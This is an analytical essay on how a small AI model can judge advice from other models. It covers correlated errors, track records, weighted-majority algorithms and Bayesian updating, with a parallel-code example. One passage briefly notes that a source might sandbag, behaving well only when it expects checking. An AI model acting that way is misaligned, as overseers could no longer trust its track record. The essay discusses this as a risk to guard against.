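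Measurements suggest that this is a serious problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten small open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more than nine times in ten, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4. For comparison, the model in the table above that shares some of A's mistakes has an error correlation with A of 0.4.

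Consulting models from different companies may not provide independence, because in the same experiment frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as models from one provider. The evidence on what produces shared errors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among models with shared characteristics, and also among more accurate models. But in *Shared Item-Level Error*, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. A recipient that knew only the models' names would have to guess how independent they were.

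Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The small model would have done better to follow the best of the 15 than the majority, but only if it could tell which one was best.

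Reliability matters as well as independence. Hossain and colleagues combined frontier and open-weight judges into a panel of 11 that was worth 3.8 independent judges, far more than the three frontier models were worth together. Yet the majority vote of those three was right slightly more often, 93.3 per cent of the time against the panel's 91.5. This fits Goldman's view that the weight of a group's opinion depends on both how reliable its members are and how independent they are, so a small group can outweigh a large one.

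The small model's own opinion is also one of the votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, among sources that are wrong equally often, the most damaging is the one whose errors match the wrong answer the recipient already favours. If the small model finds "safe" convincing because it shares the source's misconception, its agreement adds very little evidence that "safe" is correct.

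### Can a follower be a good judge of experts?

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Suppose sensible people who know a forecaster's record all accept her forecast of a cold day. They have no view of their own about the weather, but they may be good judges of forecasters, so their acceptance is some evidence that she is worth believing. Coady thinks Goldman's formal argument wrongly assumes that hearing from the followers gives a novice no reason to change how much weight the original expert deserves.

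A simple example supports Coady's point. Suppose model A is equally likely to be a good adviser, which is right 95 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which is right 50 per cent of the time. If half of all such functions are safe, a function that A calls safe has a 72.5 per cent chance of being safe. Model B can't analyse functions, but it has tested many advisers and repeats only the answers of good ones. If B's tests are accurate and it repeats A's answer, the small model can infer that A is good, and the chance rises to 95 per cent.

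But this case seems consistent with Goldman's inequality. A is more likely to be a good adviser if its answer is true, and B repeats only good advisers, so B is more likely to agree with A if the function is safe than if it isn't. Relative to the small model's evidence, then, B isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's example does refute the looser idea that a copied opinion can never count.

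Barnett reaches a similar result by asking what the novice could have predicted. If the small model has no information about the results of B's tests of A, B's agreement counts as evidence about A. If it already has the information that B approved of A, it could have predicted that B would repeat A's answer, so the repetition adds no evidence beyond the approval. An engineer whose system forwards each question to the model it predicts will answer best should therefore record why the system chose that model, and should not count the forwarded answer as a second endorsement.

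### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Grundmann points out that the appeal to agreement is circular, because agreement is good evidence only if it comes from experts, and a novice has to know who the experts are before counting them. For human experts, he proposes treating membership of the scientific community as a rough sign of expertise, as long as science is working properly, because science selects its members through training, competition and criticism. No comparable institution decides which models may offer advice on parallel programming, and anyone can put a model online.

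Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that every one of Goldman's criteria has this kind of difficulty. Climate sceptics can produce smooth rebuttals and people with excellent credentials, and they accuse mainstream scientists of having financial interests too. They also call the scientific consensus groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, because some reliance is normal and necessary. Levy compares the novice to an expert judging someone else's field. Such experts are usually unreliable, and he sees no reason to expect novices to do better.

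Levy doesn't deny that people use these criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so, but he thinks the criteria only extend trust people already have, as when someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors. A person who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong experts.

Levy's argument seems right about a small model that has only its sources' messages to go on. Such a model can't determine from ten replies whether the ten models that wrote them share their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues could measure this only because they already had trusted labels for more than a thousand examples.

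A developer can supply such labels by planting faults in several hundred functions, then measuring each source's accuracy and how often two sources miss the same fault. This avoids most of Levy's difficulty, because the developer doesn't have to decide which of two experts sounds more credible. The small model then trusts the sources because it trusts the developer who chose them, which Levy would accept if the developer deserves that trust. Levy recommends changing people's surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness match reliability, and a developer controls a model's surroundings far more than any government controls a citizen's. The small model still has to use the information, though, and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of models did worse than their best member even when told which member it was.

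The developer may also be a novice. An engineer can plant a fault in a counter, but a company that wants a medical adviser for its models will probably have to ask doctors to write the test, and then it has to choose the doctors. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes a similar point about regulators, who can require an evaluation but rarely know enough about the subject to design one. Engineers can also plant only the kinds of fault they know about. If a source is valuable because it finds faults no engineer has thought of, the test won't show how often it is right about those. On those claims, the developer is in much the same position as Levy's novice until something happens that shows whether the source was right.

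## What can a track record show?

Goldman thought a source's past answers might be a novice's best evidence. A small model that can't work out whether a function is safe to run in parallel can still count how many of a source's earlier verdicts turned out right.

The record has to be long enough to show which source is more reliable, though. Suppose source A is right 95 per cent of the time, source B is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. After five questions, A will be ahead only about 57 per cent of the time and B about 8 per cent of the time, and they will tie the rest of the time. After 50 questions, A will be ahead about 99 per cent of the time.

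### Weighing sources by their mistakes

The small model can't always wait for 50 answers before it acts. Computer scientists study what to do in the meantime as "prediction with expert advice", and *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) applies their methods to Goldman's problem. In each round, the sources make predictions, and the recipient sees them, makes its own, and then learns the outcome. The recipient tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the number of mistakes it has made minus the number made by the source that has made the fewest.

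*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) starts with a simple version of the method called the weighted majority algorithm. Every source begins with a weight of 1. The recipient adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. When it learns the correct answer, it multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is the fraction of its weight a source loses for each mistake and is at most one half. Here are four rounds with two sources and η set to one half.

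| Question | A's answer | B's answer | Truth | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | safe | unsafe | safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If A and B disagree on the fifth question, the small model will follow A. It can't do too much worse than the better source. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so with η at one half, the total falls by at least a quarter. But the total can never fall below the weight of the better source, which halves only when that source is wrong. If the better source makes ten mistakes, the small model can therefore make at most 26.

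The gap between ten and twenty-six is large because the small model's choice is predictable. If A and B always disagree, and the one with more weight is always wrong, the small model will be wrong every time, while the better source will be wrong only about half the time. Arora and colleagues fix this by having the small model choose at random in proportion to the weights, so that even an opponent who knew the weights couldn't make it wrong every time. On the fifth question, it would follow A with probability two thirds.

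A common variant of the random rule multiplies a source's weight by e^(−η) after each mistake. For N sources and T questions, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give the standard bound:

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the recipient is slower to abandon a bad source, and the second grows with η, because the recipient overreacts when a good source has bad luck. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses this bound in a study of bidding.

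With two sources and 1,000 questions, the best η is about 0.074, so each mistake reduces a source's weight by about 7 per cent. The small model can then expect to make at most 19 more mistakes than the better source, or about 2 per cent of the questions. Over 10,000 questions the bound is 59, or only 0.6 per cent. The small model could count its own judgement as a third source, which would raise the bound for 1,000 questions to 23. Having a hundred sources would raise it only to 48.

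Arora and colleagues point out that the proof makes no assumption about the order of events and allows the experts to be correlated in any way. This is surprising, since correlated errors cause so much trouble when a recipient counts votes. But the bound only compares the recipient with its best source. If every source wrongly rates a library call as safe, the small model will make the same mistake and its regret will be zero. Herrmann accepts this limit, arguing that a non-expert can't reasonably expect to do well when none of the experts does.

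Herrmann also says that the method answers Goldman's question partly by changing it, since a novice who uses these weights never has to choose between the experts.

### Marking the answers

To update the weights, the small model has to find out who was right, so the outcomes must be ones it can check, which Goldman calls exoteric. Herrmann gives the example of a novice watching two mathematicians solve a problem that she can't solve herself. She can't judge them by their past answers unless she can tell which were correct, but a reliable computer that checks the answers would be enough. An engineer could give the small model a similar check by running each function many times in parallel and comparing the results with those of a single-threaded run.

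Such tests will miss some faults, which can make a record seriously misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are unsafe, and testing exposes the fault in 30 of them. A source that judges every function correctly will call 20 functions unsafe that pass the tests, so the engineer will score it at 98 per cent. A source that always says "safe" will score 97 per cent. If testing exposed only 20 of the faults, the two scores would swap. The weights would then favour the source that always says "safe", and asking more questions would not correct this.

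The question also has to be clear enough for the answer to be marked right or wrong. Herrmann recommends a test that Philip Tetlock used in his research on political forecasts: a question passes if a clairvoyant could say who was right without asking what anyone had meant. "Is this function safe to run in parallel?" probably fails, because if the function broke, someone defending the source could say the source had meant safe on eight threads, or with the previous version of the library. "Will the count be correct after two million calls on eight threads with version 3?" is much better.

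Checking every answer may take too many resources. Castro and colleagues show that a recipient can check only some answers and keep the same bound on its regret. It decides at random whether to check, with a probability that depends on how divided the sources are. For small η, this probability is about 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of the weight behind "safe". The recipient therefore always checks when the weight is evenly split, checks about 36 per cent of the time when it is split 90 to 10, and never checks when the sources are unanimous. If it finds a mistake when the chance of checking was 36 per cent, it counts that mistake about 2.8 times to make up for mistakes in answers it didn't check.

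Skipping unanimous answers makes sense if the goal is to match the best source, because when every source is wrong, the best one is too. But a recipient using this scheme would never catch a mistake that all its sources share, so the scheme is less suitable for whoever owns the customer records. An engineer who cares about such mistakes should also check some unanimous answers.

The engineer also has to decide which answers belong in the same record. Suppose source A is right 95 per cent of the time about code it can read and 60 per cent of the time about closed libraries, while source B is right 85 per cent of the time about both. If nine questions in ten are about readable code, A's overall score is 91.5 per cent, and a small model that keeps one weight for each source will come to follow A even on closed libraries, where B is much better. Herrmann discusses the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's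 remedy of keeping separate weights for each kind of question, but this makes each record shorter. Splitting 1,000 questions evenly into ten kinds raises the total bound from 19 extra mistakes to 59, although these are now counted against the best source for each kind, which may be a much higher standard.

### When the sources follow each other

Herrmann's novice only takes advice, but many AI systems also give it. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community whose members do both and finds that even complete, correctly marked records can make them less accurate.

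Each agent in Huang's model tries to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. At every step it tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs, and some agents update more accurately than others. Each agent has a public record, which is its average score for predicting the next toss. Most agents also average the beliefs of the agents with the best records into their own. They differ in how much weight they give other agents and in how many they consult, from the top 5 per cent to the top half.

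Huang compared this community with one whose members kept the same records but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. Averaged over 600 runs of 100 steps, agents who listened to the best performers were less accurate than agents who listened to no one. The agents whom others consulted most were also much less likely to be the most accurate.

The cause is early luck. After a few tosses, some agents have good records by chance, and the others move towards their beliefs. Later tosses don't correct this, because once everyone believes nearly the same thing, their records no longer distinguish them. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and an agent who believes 70 per cent and one who believes 72 per cent will have almost identical scores. They would need roughly 8,400 tosses before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its standard error.

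Huang tried two changes. When the agents waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly as soon as they began consulting. When half the agents chose their advisers at random, accuracy improved only modestly, because some of them were listening to poor performers. Huang doubts that scientists can often wait, since experiments are expensive and reviewers expect them to take well-known results into account.

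A developer can avoid much of this problem by recording each source's answer before the source sees anyone else's. The record then measures the source's own ability, as it did in Huang's comparison group. This is harder when developers train models on each other's outputs, because the copying happens before anyone asks a question. A small η also helps, because it makes the weights change more slowly. If A is right and B is wrong on the first five questions, A's share of the weight rises from 50 to 97 per cent when each mistake halves a source's weight, but only to 59 per cent when η is 0.074. Huang suggests that slow learning is one reason a similar model by Bruner and Holman gave much more hopeful results.

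### Do language models use the records they see?

An engineer can program these rules in a few lines, but a language model often has to judge a source from the past answers it finds in its context. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models do this well. They showed a model five past questions with the answers of two other models, called peers, followed by a new question and the peers' answers to it. One peer was always right and the other was always wrong. The researchers trained the model by rewarding correct final answers.

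Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, scored 73.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems called Math500 when shown the peers' answers without their reasoning, compared with 64.9 per cent after similar training with no peers. The researchers then swapped the peers on the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record would now do terribly, but accuracy fell only to 62.2 per cent. The model seems to have made little use of the history and chosen whichever answer looked better to it. The drop may even be mostly noise, because the reported percentages suggest that the test had only about 37 questions, which would make the drop four questions.

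When both peers were wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 5.4 per cent. It could solve well over half of such problems alone, but it almost always accepted one of the wrong answers. It had learned to choose between the peers' answers, and the reward did little to encourage anything else, because on every training question one of the peers had been right.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees the summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. This puts into practice Fricker's advice to judge a speaker's trustworthiness before considering how plausible the statement is. The researchers also gave the model a separate reward in the first stage, worth 1 if it named the reliable peer and 0 if it didn't.

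With two stages and only the reward for final answers, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 rose from 73.0 to 75.7 per cent. Adding the reward for naming the reliable peer raised it to 81.1 per cent. On coding problems, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 77.0 per cent with the first reward alone and to 89.2 per cent with both. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy with two stages and both rewards reached 100 per cent on Math500 and on the coding problems.

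The stages had to be kept separate. When the researchers added the naming reward to the original one-stage method, accuracy on Math500 fell from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent. In training, the peer with the good record was always right on the current question too, so the model could earn the reward by naming the peer whose current answer looked right, without learning anything from the history.

Zhou and colleagues then tried harder questions with four peers, three of which argued persuasively for wrong answers in some tests. A two-stage Qwen 3-4B answered 85.6 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, while a model about eight times its size that saw the same answers but not the history scored 75.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, improved from 90 to 100 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

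These experiments also show that marking old answers can take skill. The history contained no answer key, so the models had to judge which past answers were right. Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable peer 96.7 per cent of the time on the general-knowledge questions but only 52.5 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would give 25. Frontier models scored at least 85 per cent on both. A weaker recipient can learn less from an unmarked record, so a developer who has the correct answers should include them.

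### The cost of trusting the record

A model that has learned to rely on a track record will follow a trusted peer even when the peer is wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash got 90.0 per cent right with no peers. With the two-stage method, it got 97.5 per cent right in normal conditions and 35.0 per cent when the researchers swapped the peers. Zhou and colleagues take falls like this as confirmation that the method works, since a model that ignored the record wouldn't be misled by it. That is true, but the model also lost a lot of accuracy on questions it could mostly have answered by itself.

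How much this matters depends on how often trusted peers are wrong. If p is the probability that the trusted peer is right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the method is roughly 97.5p + 35(1 − p) per cent. This is higher than the 90 per cent it gets alone only if p is above 0.88. The comparison assumes that the model alone would still get 90 per cent right on the questions its peer gets wrong, which is probably too generous, since those questions are likely to be harder. The threshold is also imprecise because the test had only 40 questions. Still, a strong recipient benefits from following an adviser's record only if the adviser is very reliable, while a weak recipient has less accuracy to lose.

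Some models were much less vulnerable. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6 to 81.1 per cent in the swapped test, which the researchers attribute to its checking the answers for itself. They also showed models their own independent reasoning on the question alongside the peers' answers. When every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash from 35.0 to 55.0 per cent on GPQA without lowering its normal score. That is still far below 90 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues think training should include cases where trusted peers are wrong.

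In these experiments, the peers in the history were nearly always either very good or very bad, so five answers were enough to tell them apart. Real advisers may be much closer together. If a source is equally likely to be right 95 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time, five correct answers in a row raise the chance that it is the more accurate kind to only 70 per cent. A model that had learned to trust any source with five correct answers out of five would trust this one far too much.

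### From checked claims to unchecked ones

All of these methods score a source on questions whose answers someone has checked, but help is most useful to the small model where no one has checked the answers. Huang notes that people often extend a track record from one kind of question to another, for instance when they treat success in making electric cars as evidence of future success with electric helicopters. This is reasonable if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that affect the source's accuracy.

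Galileo faced this problem with the telescope. People could check its view of a distant tower by walking there, but they couldn't check its view of Jupiter's moons that way, and most scholars believed that the heavens followed different laws from the earth. Galileo challenged that belief by pointing to changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens. He also distributed telescopes to other astronomers, whose observations increasingly agreed.

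Agreement among models is much weaker support, since they can share the same mistakes. The small model therefore has to rely mainly on the other half of Galileo's case, which is some reason to think that the source reaches its answers the same way whether or not they are checked. If the source finds shared variables by tracing every write in the code, and does this equally well whether or not anyone will test the program, its record on tested programs should carry over to untested ones. The record may not carry over at all if the source does well on the tested programs because similar ones were in its training data.

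Whether an answer can be checked often does affect how reliable it is, partly because training on answers that no one can check rewards whatever looks good, as *The no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* points out. A source might also behave well only when it expects someone to check. But even a sincere source can be accurate on tasks that can be checked and inaccurate on those that can't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that safety research done by AI systems will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage it. The errors come from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to misjudge in consistent ways. A system could have an excellent record on experiments with measurable results and still be wrong about whether those experiments measured the right thing.

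A track record can mislead if it covers only claims that are easy to check, but an engineer can detect this if the other claims are expensive to check rather than impossible. Suppose tests can settle 80 per cent of the questions about parallel code, and a source is right on 98 per cent of those but only 70 per cent of the rest. Its record will show 98 per cent, although it is right only 92.4 per cent of the time overall. If an engineer could pay an expert to settle the remaining questions by inspecting the code, checking a random sample of 50 would probably reveal the problem. The sample has to be random, because an engineer who picks the questions that are easiest to inspect may overestimate the source's accuracy again.

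When no one can check a source's claims, a developer can still measure how its accuracy changes on other claims as checking gets harder. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a rough ordering for research, from tasks that aim to raise a score, through ordinary experimental science, to conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. For parallel code, the developer might compare the source's accuracy on faults that show up within a second of testing, after a day, and only after months of use. If the source is right about 97, 93 and 85 per cent of these, the small model should estimate its accuracy at below 85 per cent for faults that no one will ever observe. If its accuracy is the same at every level, the small model has some reason to trust it on the unobserved faults too, though the source could still fail on them for reasons unrelated to how hard they are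 to check.

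## How far should one report move a belief?

The small model can estimate how often a source is right from the source's record. It still has to decide what to believe when the source reports something the model had rated unlikely.

Suppose the customer count is too low, and exactly one of four functions, A, B, C and D, caused the error. After processing the code, the small model assigns a probability of 0.7 to A and 0.1 to each of the others. It then queries the larger model, which is right 90 per cent of the time on such questions, and its answer is B.

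Bayes' rule tells the small model how to combine the two opinions. For each function, it multiplies the probability it gave that function before by the chance that the larger model would say B if that function were the faulty one. It then divides each product by the sum of all four, so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, where y is a possible answer and v is the answer the source gave:

P(y | source says v) ∝ P(y) × P(source says v | y)

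The source's reliability, r, is the chance that it gives the right answer, which here is 0.9 whichever function is at fault. So if B is at fault, the chance that the source answers "B" is 0.9. But the small model also needs the chance of that answer when another function is at fault, and r doesn't determine it. If A is at fault, the three wrong answers have a combined chance of 0.1, which could be divided among them in many ways.

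The table below shows two of them. In the first, the larger model spreads its errors evenly, so each wrong answer has a chance of one in thirty. In the second, whenever A is at fault and the larger model gets it wrong, it names B. That could happen if a fault in A shows up while B is running, and the larger model tends to name the function where the symptom appears.

| Faulty function | Before | Chance of "B", even errors | After | Chance of "B", A mistaken for B | After |
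|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.19 | 0.100 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.02 |

The larger model is right equally often in both cases, but the probability of B reaches 0.75 in one and only 0.54 in the other. If the model made errors just as often but never mistook A for B, the probability of B would rise to 0.93.

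### Why one trust score isn't enough

The difference comes from the comparison between B and its main rival, A, which the small model initially thought was seven times as likely. If the source spreads its errors evenly, the report multiplies the odds of B against A by 27, which is 0.9 divided by one thirtieth. If the source's only error when the correct answer is A is to say "B", the report multiplies those odds by just 9. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* splits this multiplier into two factors. The first, r/(1 − r), depends only on the source's reliability, r, and is 9 in both cases. The second is 1 divided by the share of the source's errors that would land on the reported answer, which gives 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. A single trust score can capture both factors only if the source spreads its errors evenly.

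This affects what the small model should do as well as how confident it should be. If the larger model's errors are equally likely in either direction, the small model should switch from A to B whenever r is above 0.7. If the larger model's typical mistake is to say B when the answer is A, r has to be above 0.875 before the small model should switch.

Pierre-Simon Laplace made the same point two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Someone draws one ticket from a thousand, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. If a lying witness would be equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the chance that 79 was drawn is 9 in 10. But if the witness has an interest in announcing 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the chance falls to 9 in 120. It falls because more of the witness's lies name 79, even though the witness lies no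 more often than before.

In the example with four functions, the small model favoured A, so it didn't share the larger model's mistake. It is worse off when both models make the same mistake. Imagine 100 cases in which A is at fault. The small model wrongly blames B in 20 of them, and the larger model wrongly blames B in 10. If their mistakes are independent, the larger model will blame B in about two of the small model's 20 bad cases. If the same symptom misleads both, all ten of the larger model's mistakes may be among those 20. In that case, the larger model will agree with the small model in half of its bad cases, rather than the tenth expected if their mistakes were independent.

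If the small model has ruled out C and D and gives B 0.6 and A 0.4, the report should multiply the odds on B by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), which raises B to 0.73. A small model that ignored the shared mistake would multiply by 9 and get 0.93. One that also assumed errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers would multiply by 27 and get 0.98. Errors typical of the recipient's own kind are therefore the dangerous ones, because the recipient can mistake them for confirmation. Strictly, the chance in the formula has to take account of everything the recipient already knows, including its own first guess.

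It is a poor assumption that language models' errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. On the four-option tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models choosing wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both were wrong, one pair of related Llama models picked the same option 97 per cent of the time.

### When a second report depends on the first

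If a second source also says B, the small model multiplies again, but it has to use the chance of the second report given the first:

P(y | both say v) ∝ P(y) × P(first says v | y) × P(second says v | y, first said v)

Suppose the second source is also right 90 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly. If it is independent of the first, B rises from 0.75 to 0.99. If it always repeats the first, the last factor is 1 for every function and B stays at 0.75. If it repeats the first half the time and otherwise works out its own answer, B rises to 0.85, less than half the increase from an independent source.

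*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats reports as independent when each source responds only to the fact it is reporting on, and not to other sources' reports or other facts. The requirement about other facts is easy to forget, and a misleading code comment that fools two sources violates it.

A small chance of such a shared failure matters more as reports pile up. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something, such as a misleading line in a log they all read, makes every source say B whatever the truth is. Otherwise the sources are independent, r is 0.9, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. The probability of B is 0.70 after one report and 0.89 after two or three, but it falls to 0.80 after ten unanimous reports and 0.37 after thirty. Thirty independent sources that are each wrong a tenth of the time should produce about three dissenters. Even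 if B were right, they would all say B only about 4 per cent of the time, so a shared failure better explains thirty unanimous reports. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally how unanimous evidence can lower confidence when a systemic failure is possible.

### When the recipient doesn't know how reliable the source is

So far the small model has known r exactly, which it rarely will. It might instead think the larger model is equally likely to be always right or right 80 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly. The average reliability is then 0.9, and when the larger model says B, the small model's probability for B rises to 0.75, as before. For a single report, only the average matters. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, find the same in a well-known model by the philosopher Erik Olsson,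 which tracks a range of possible reliabilities but uses only their mean to update the belief.

The report should change how much the small model trusts the source. A source that is always right would report B only if B were at fault, which has a probability of 0.1. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time would report B with a probability of 0.14, because it sometimes reports B by mistake. So a report of B lowers the probability that the larger model is always right from 0.5 to 0.42. A report of A, which the small model expected, would have raised it to 0.55. The small model shouldn't then lower its probability for B because it trusts the source less, since the 0.75 already accounts for that.

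After the report, the recipient's beliefs about the claim and about the source's reliability are linked. If an engineer later confirms that B was at fault, the probability that the source is perfect rises to 0.56, and if the engineer finds that it was A, that probability drops to zero. A recipient that keeps only two separate numbers, one for the claim and one for the source, loses this link. Merdes and colleagues point out that its conclusions will then depend on the order in which reports arrive, which is hard to defend as rational. The recipient can avoid this by storing the reports themselves and recalculating from the beginning each time, which is tedious for a person but fairly easy for software.

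A recipient that never checks a source's answers may not be able to learn r from how well the source's claims fit what it already believes. Merdes and colleagues simulated recipients that received ten reports from one source about one claim and never learned whether the claim was true. Some revised their trust after each report, and others kept it fixed at about two thirds. The two groups were about equally accurate when they started out undecided about the claim. Those that revised their trust also failed to recognise sources that were consistently wrong.

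Ten reports that a function is safe are equally consistent with a source that is always right about a safe function and a source that is always wrong about an unsafe one. The recipient can only tell these cases apart from its starting beliefs, because more reports of the same kind would fit both equally well.

### Surprising claims

A low prior therefore counts against both the claim and whoever made it. People seem to reason this way too. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and attributed them to a nurse or a drug addict. Participants trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, and gave a claim more weight when it came from a reliable source.

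But two claims that were equally improbable beforehand can deserve different amounts of belief when the same witness reports them. Laplace compares the ticket with an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says the white ball was drawn. Drawing it is as improbable as drawing ticket 79, but the report has only a 9 in 1,008 chance of being true. A false report about the ticket could name any of 999 numbers, so it would rarely name 79, whereas a false report about a black ball can only be "white". In code review, "the fault is on line 4,312" is like the report about the ticket, and "this well-tested library has a fault" is like the report about the white ball.

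This also explains an exception that Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call "too odd not to be true". Suppose two independent sources are each right half the time. If they agree on which of two equally likely functions is faulty, the small model has learned nothing, because the sources do no better than coin tosses. If they agree on one of a hundred equally likely functions, the chance that they are right is 99 per cent, because two mistaken sources would rarely pick the same function. The claim that was less likely beforehand ends up more credible, provided the sources are independent and their mistakes don't favour a particular wrong answer.

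When a report surprises a weaker recipient, that is also evidence that the recipient's own prior was wrong. The calculation assumes that the small model's 0.1 for B is accurate, meaning that a tenth of the functions it rates at 0.1 are faulty. If three in ten are faulty, a report of B from a source whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers should raise the probability of B to 0.92. A recipient with poor priors will also trust its adviser less for disagreeing with it, even though those disagreements are the main reason to have an adviser.

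### Which of these numbers could a model get?

The small model's prior is the easiest to obtain, as long as someone records it before the report arrives. *Evidence Integration* measures it by sampling a model's answers 48 times with no outside suggestion and by reading the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. An engineer can then use questions with known answers to check how often the answers a model rates at 0.7 are correct, and adjust its priors accordingly. *Evidence Integration* also finds that models depart a good deal from the Bayesian standard once the suggestion appears.

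A source's reliability, r, can be estimated from its track record. Estimating the pattern of its errors takes far more data, because only the cases it got wrong count. If an engineer plants 200 faults of A's kind, a source with r at 0.9 will get about 20 wrong. If it says B in ten of those, the estimated share of its errors that are B is 50 per cent, plus or minus about 22 points. The labels must also stand for kinds of answer that recur, such as blaming the function where the symptom appears, since a particular function will probably come up only once. Where the answer is a page of new code, nobody can list all the alternatives.

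The small model can still estimate how likely the source would be to give the answer it gave if the small model's own answer were right. Its own mistakes are a rough guide. If its answer is A, but it samples itself 48 times and most of the other answers are B, a source trained on similar text may well confuse the two too.

An engineer who knows the correct answers can also measure shared mistakes directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples each model five times on the same question and compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Suppose the correct answer is A, one model answers A, A, B, B, B, and the other answers A, B, B, B, C. In nine of the 25 pairs, both models give the same wrong answer, B. The measure excludes the two pairs in which both models are right, so the rate is 9 in 23, or 39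 per cent.

The recipient can't estimate some other numbers, at least from inside the conversation. It can't tell from the text of a message who wrote it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that ordinary Bayesian updating assumes a message comes from the process the recipient has in mind. Its example is a text message asking for money, which is worrying from a relative but looks like a scam from an acquaintance. A scammer would send it whether or not anyone was in need. *Evidence Integration* argues that if a forger could have written the same words, reading them can't reveal their origin, and it recommends a cryptographic tag that software checks outside the conversation. The recipient also can't estimate the chance of a shared failure that has never happened in testing, or the value of r on claims that nobody can check, so it has to start from an assumption for each.

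### Where the first estimate of r comes from

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about that assumption, though both can accept the calculation above. If an unknown system answers B and the small model has no record of it, the formula still needs a value for r. With four possible answers and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, an r of 0.25 is no better than guessing, and the probability of B stays at 0.1. An r of 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and an r of 0.9 raises it to 0.75. Collins and colleagues say that the Bayesian approach doesn't specify how to judge a source's initial reliability.

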